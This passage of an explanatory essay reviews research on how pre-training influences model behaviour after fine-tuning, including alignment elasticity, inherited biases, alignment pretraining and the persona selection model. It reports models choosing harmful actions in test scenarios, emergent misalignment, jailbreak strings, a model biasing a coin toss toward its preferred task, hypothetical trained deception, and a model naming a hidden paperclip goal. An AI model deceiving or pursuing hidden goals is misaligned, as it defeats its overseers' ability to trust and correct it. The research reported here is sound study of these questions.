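For ordinary chat, the evidence suggests that ratings select among abilities the model already has more than they add new ones. InstructGPT's French story and its explanation of code used skills that GPT-3 already had. But no experiment described here has tested human ratings on a model whose pre-training data was fully known, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did for automatic rewards.

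### Conduct that survives fine-tuning

Pre-training may also influence how a model behaves after later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to keep the output distribution they learned in pre-training and to return to it when trained further. They call this elasticity. In their theory, a small amount of new training data changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. However, the theory treats all the data as a single mixture, while developers train on it in stages.

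In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). Training backwards always gave the lower training loss. On one dataset, the loss for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. For Llama 3 on the same data, the losses were much closer, at 0.254 and 0.257. The two directions used different texts, so some of the gap could be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

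In another experiment, Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first stage initially scored higher on the behaviour it taught, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. Unsafe examples both undo a model's earlier training and teach it to be unsafe, so a fall doesn't by itself show a return to the base model. The experiment used supervised examples, and Ji and colleagues say they have not tested elasticity systematically over the whole course of training.

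Swapping the fine-tuning data between two models is a more direct way to find out what pre-training contributes. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the effect of wording on a choice. One test measured whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

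Fine-tuning brought out the biases that those scores measure, but the pre-trained model did more to determine which ones appeared. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the other's data, the overall pattern of biases depended more on which pre-trained model they had started from. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave similar results. Two pre-trained models can differ in design as well as in data, so the comparison doesn't show that the pre-training text alone was responsible. The researchers also swapped example responses, not ratings.

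Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training data included about AI. One had the ordinary mix and one had most discussion of AI removed. Each of the other two had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in situations with high stakes. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one harmful action to choose from. For some scenarios, the extra documents described similar situations, and for others they did not. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action:

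| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on scenarios they did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect, and only on the matching scenarios. A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the first and third rows may show indifference more than a tendency to do harm.

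All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with about 270,000 preference pairs. When the system prompt also asked for good conduct, the model with extra good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so the preference stage had not erased the difference. But the model with extra bad examples also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Other ways of adding the bad examples led to a lasting increase in harmful choices.

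Studies of internal activations also disagree about how much of the behaviour is present before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits early in pre-training. Adding these directions to the activations of the fully trained model still changed the same traits. Later training mostly strengthened or weakened the traits, and most of the weakening happened in the DPO stage. Similarly, DPO bypassed GPT-2's toxic neurons without removing them.

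*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a different result for seven ways a hint in the prompt can bias an answer. The researchers could read all seven biases from the activations of tuned models, but in base models only the tendency to follow an answer the user suggests was clearly present. A broad trait such as malice appears in many kinds of text, so pre-training may prepare a model for it better than for a specific reaction to hints.

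### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, bring much of this evidence together in a 2026 post on the persona selection model, an idea they note is older than the post. In this model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in order to predict text by many people. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. It describes fine-tuning as assembling the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so that the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

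Under this model, how training spreads depends on what sort of character would give the trained response. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes it on request for a class, which would explain why only the first kind of example led to emergent misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question about why people crave sugar also fits the model, because it referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would.

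Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the account. Marks and colleagues discuss several possible examples, including models claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-nonsense that can make models comply with harmful requests. They suggest that in such cases the network fails to play its character well, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will give a character the wrong figure. That may be right, but if every strange result counts as a failed performance, the account becomes hard to refute. It would be better tested by predicting the results of an experiment in advance than by explaining them afterwards.

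One of their own experiments rules out the strictest version of this view, in which a tuned model still only predicts text as a base model would. A user's message offers Claude one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and breaks off just before the result. Heads leads to a harmless probability problem and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome about half the probability. Because the model was completing the user's message, fine-tuning had affected more than the Assistant's lines. The experiment doesn't show whether the Assistant's traits carry over into other text or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

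A tuned model could also learn a rule for switching between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a well-informed character who lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be honest, so studying its traits would not reveal the deception.

The account should hold best where fine-tuning adds little, so how widely it applies depends partly on whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities, which is disputed. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training data, while in another, small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pre-training could weaken the account, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025,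 when such training grew substantially.

### "It was told to say that" and "it only repeats the internet"

When ratings shape a chatbot's response, usually nobody told the model to give it, although people often explain it that way. Raters choose between responses and don't write rules. Nobody at OpenAI told GPT-4o to validate users' doubts. Saying that a model was told to give an answer is more accurate when a system prompt contains an instruction, or when developers train the model on a fixed reply to a sensitive question. Written guidelines for raters fall in between, because they affect the model only through raters' choices.

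In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that any training after pre-training rewarded this goal. The other popular explanation, that a model only repeats the internet, is closer to the truth in this case.

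As a general account, the claim that a model repeats its training text leaves out how the model chooses between continuations. The base model in the opening example would refuse about 5% of the time. A tuned model that refuses 95% of the time uses similar words but has a very different output distribution. "Repeats" is also too strong, because models can combine what they have learned into steps that their training text never contained, as the experiment with the artificial language showed.

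Pre-training data no longer comes only from the internet. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training data and to write some of it. If ratings shaped those earlier models, they also had some influence on the text the new base model learned from. A habit in a base model may therefore have started with people's ratings of an older chat model.
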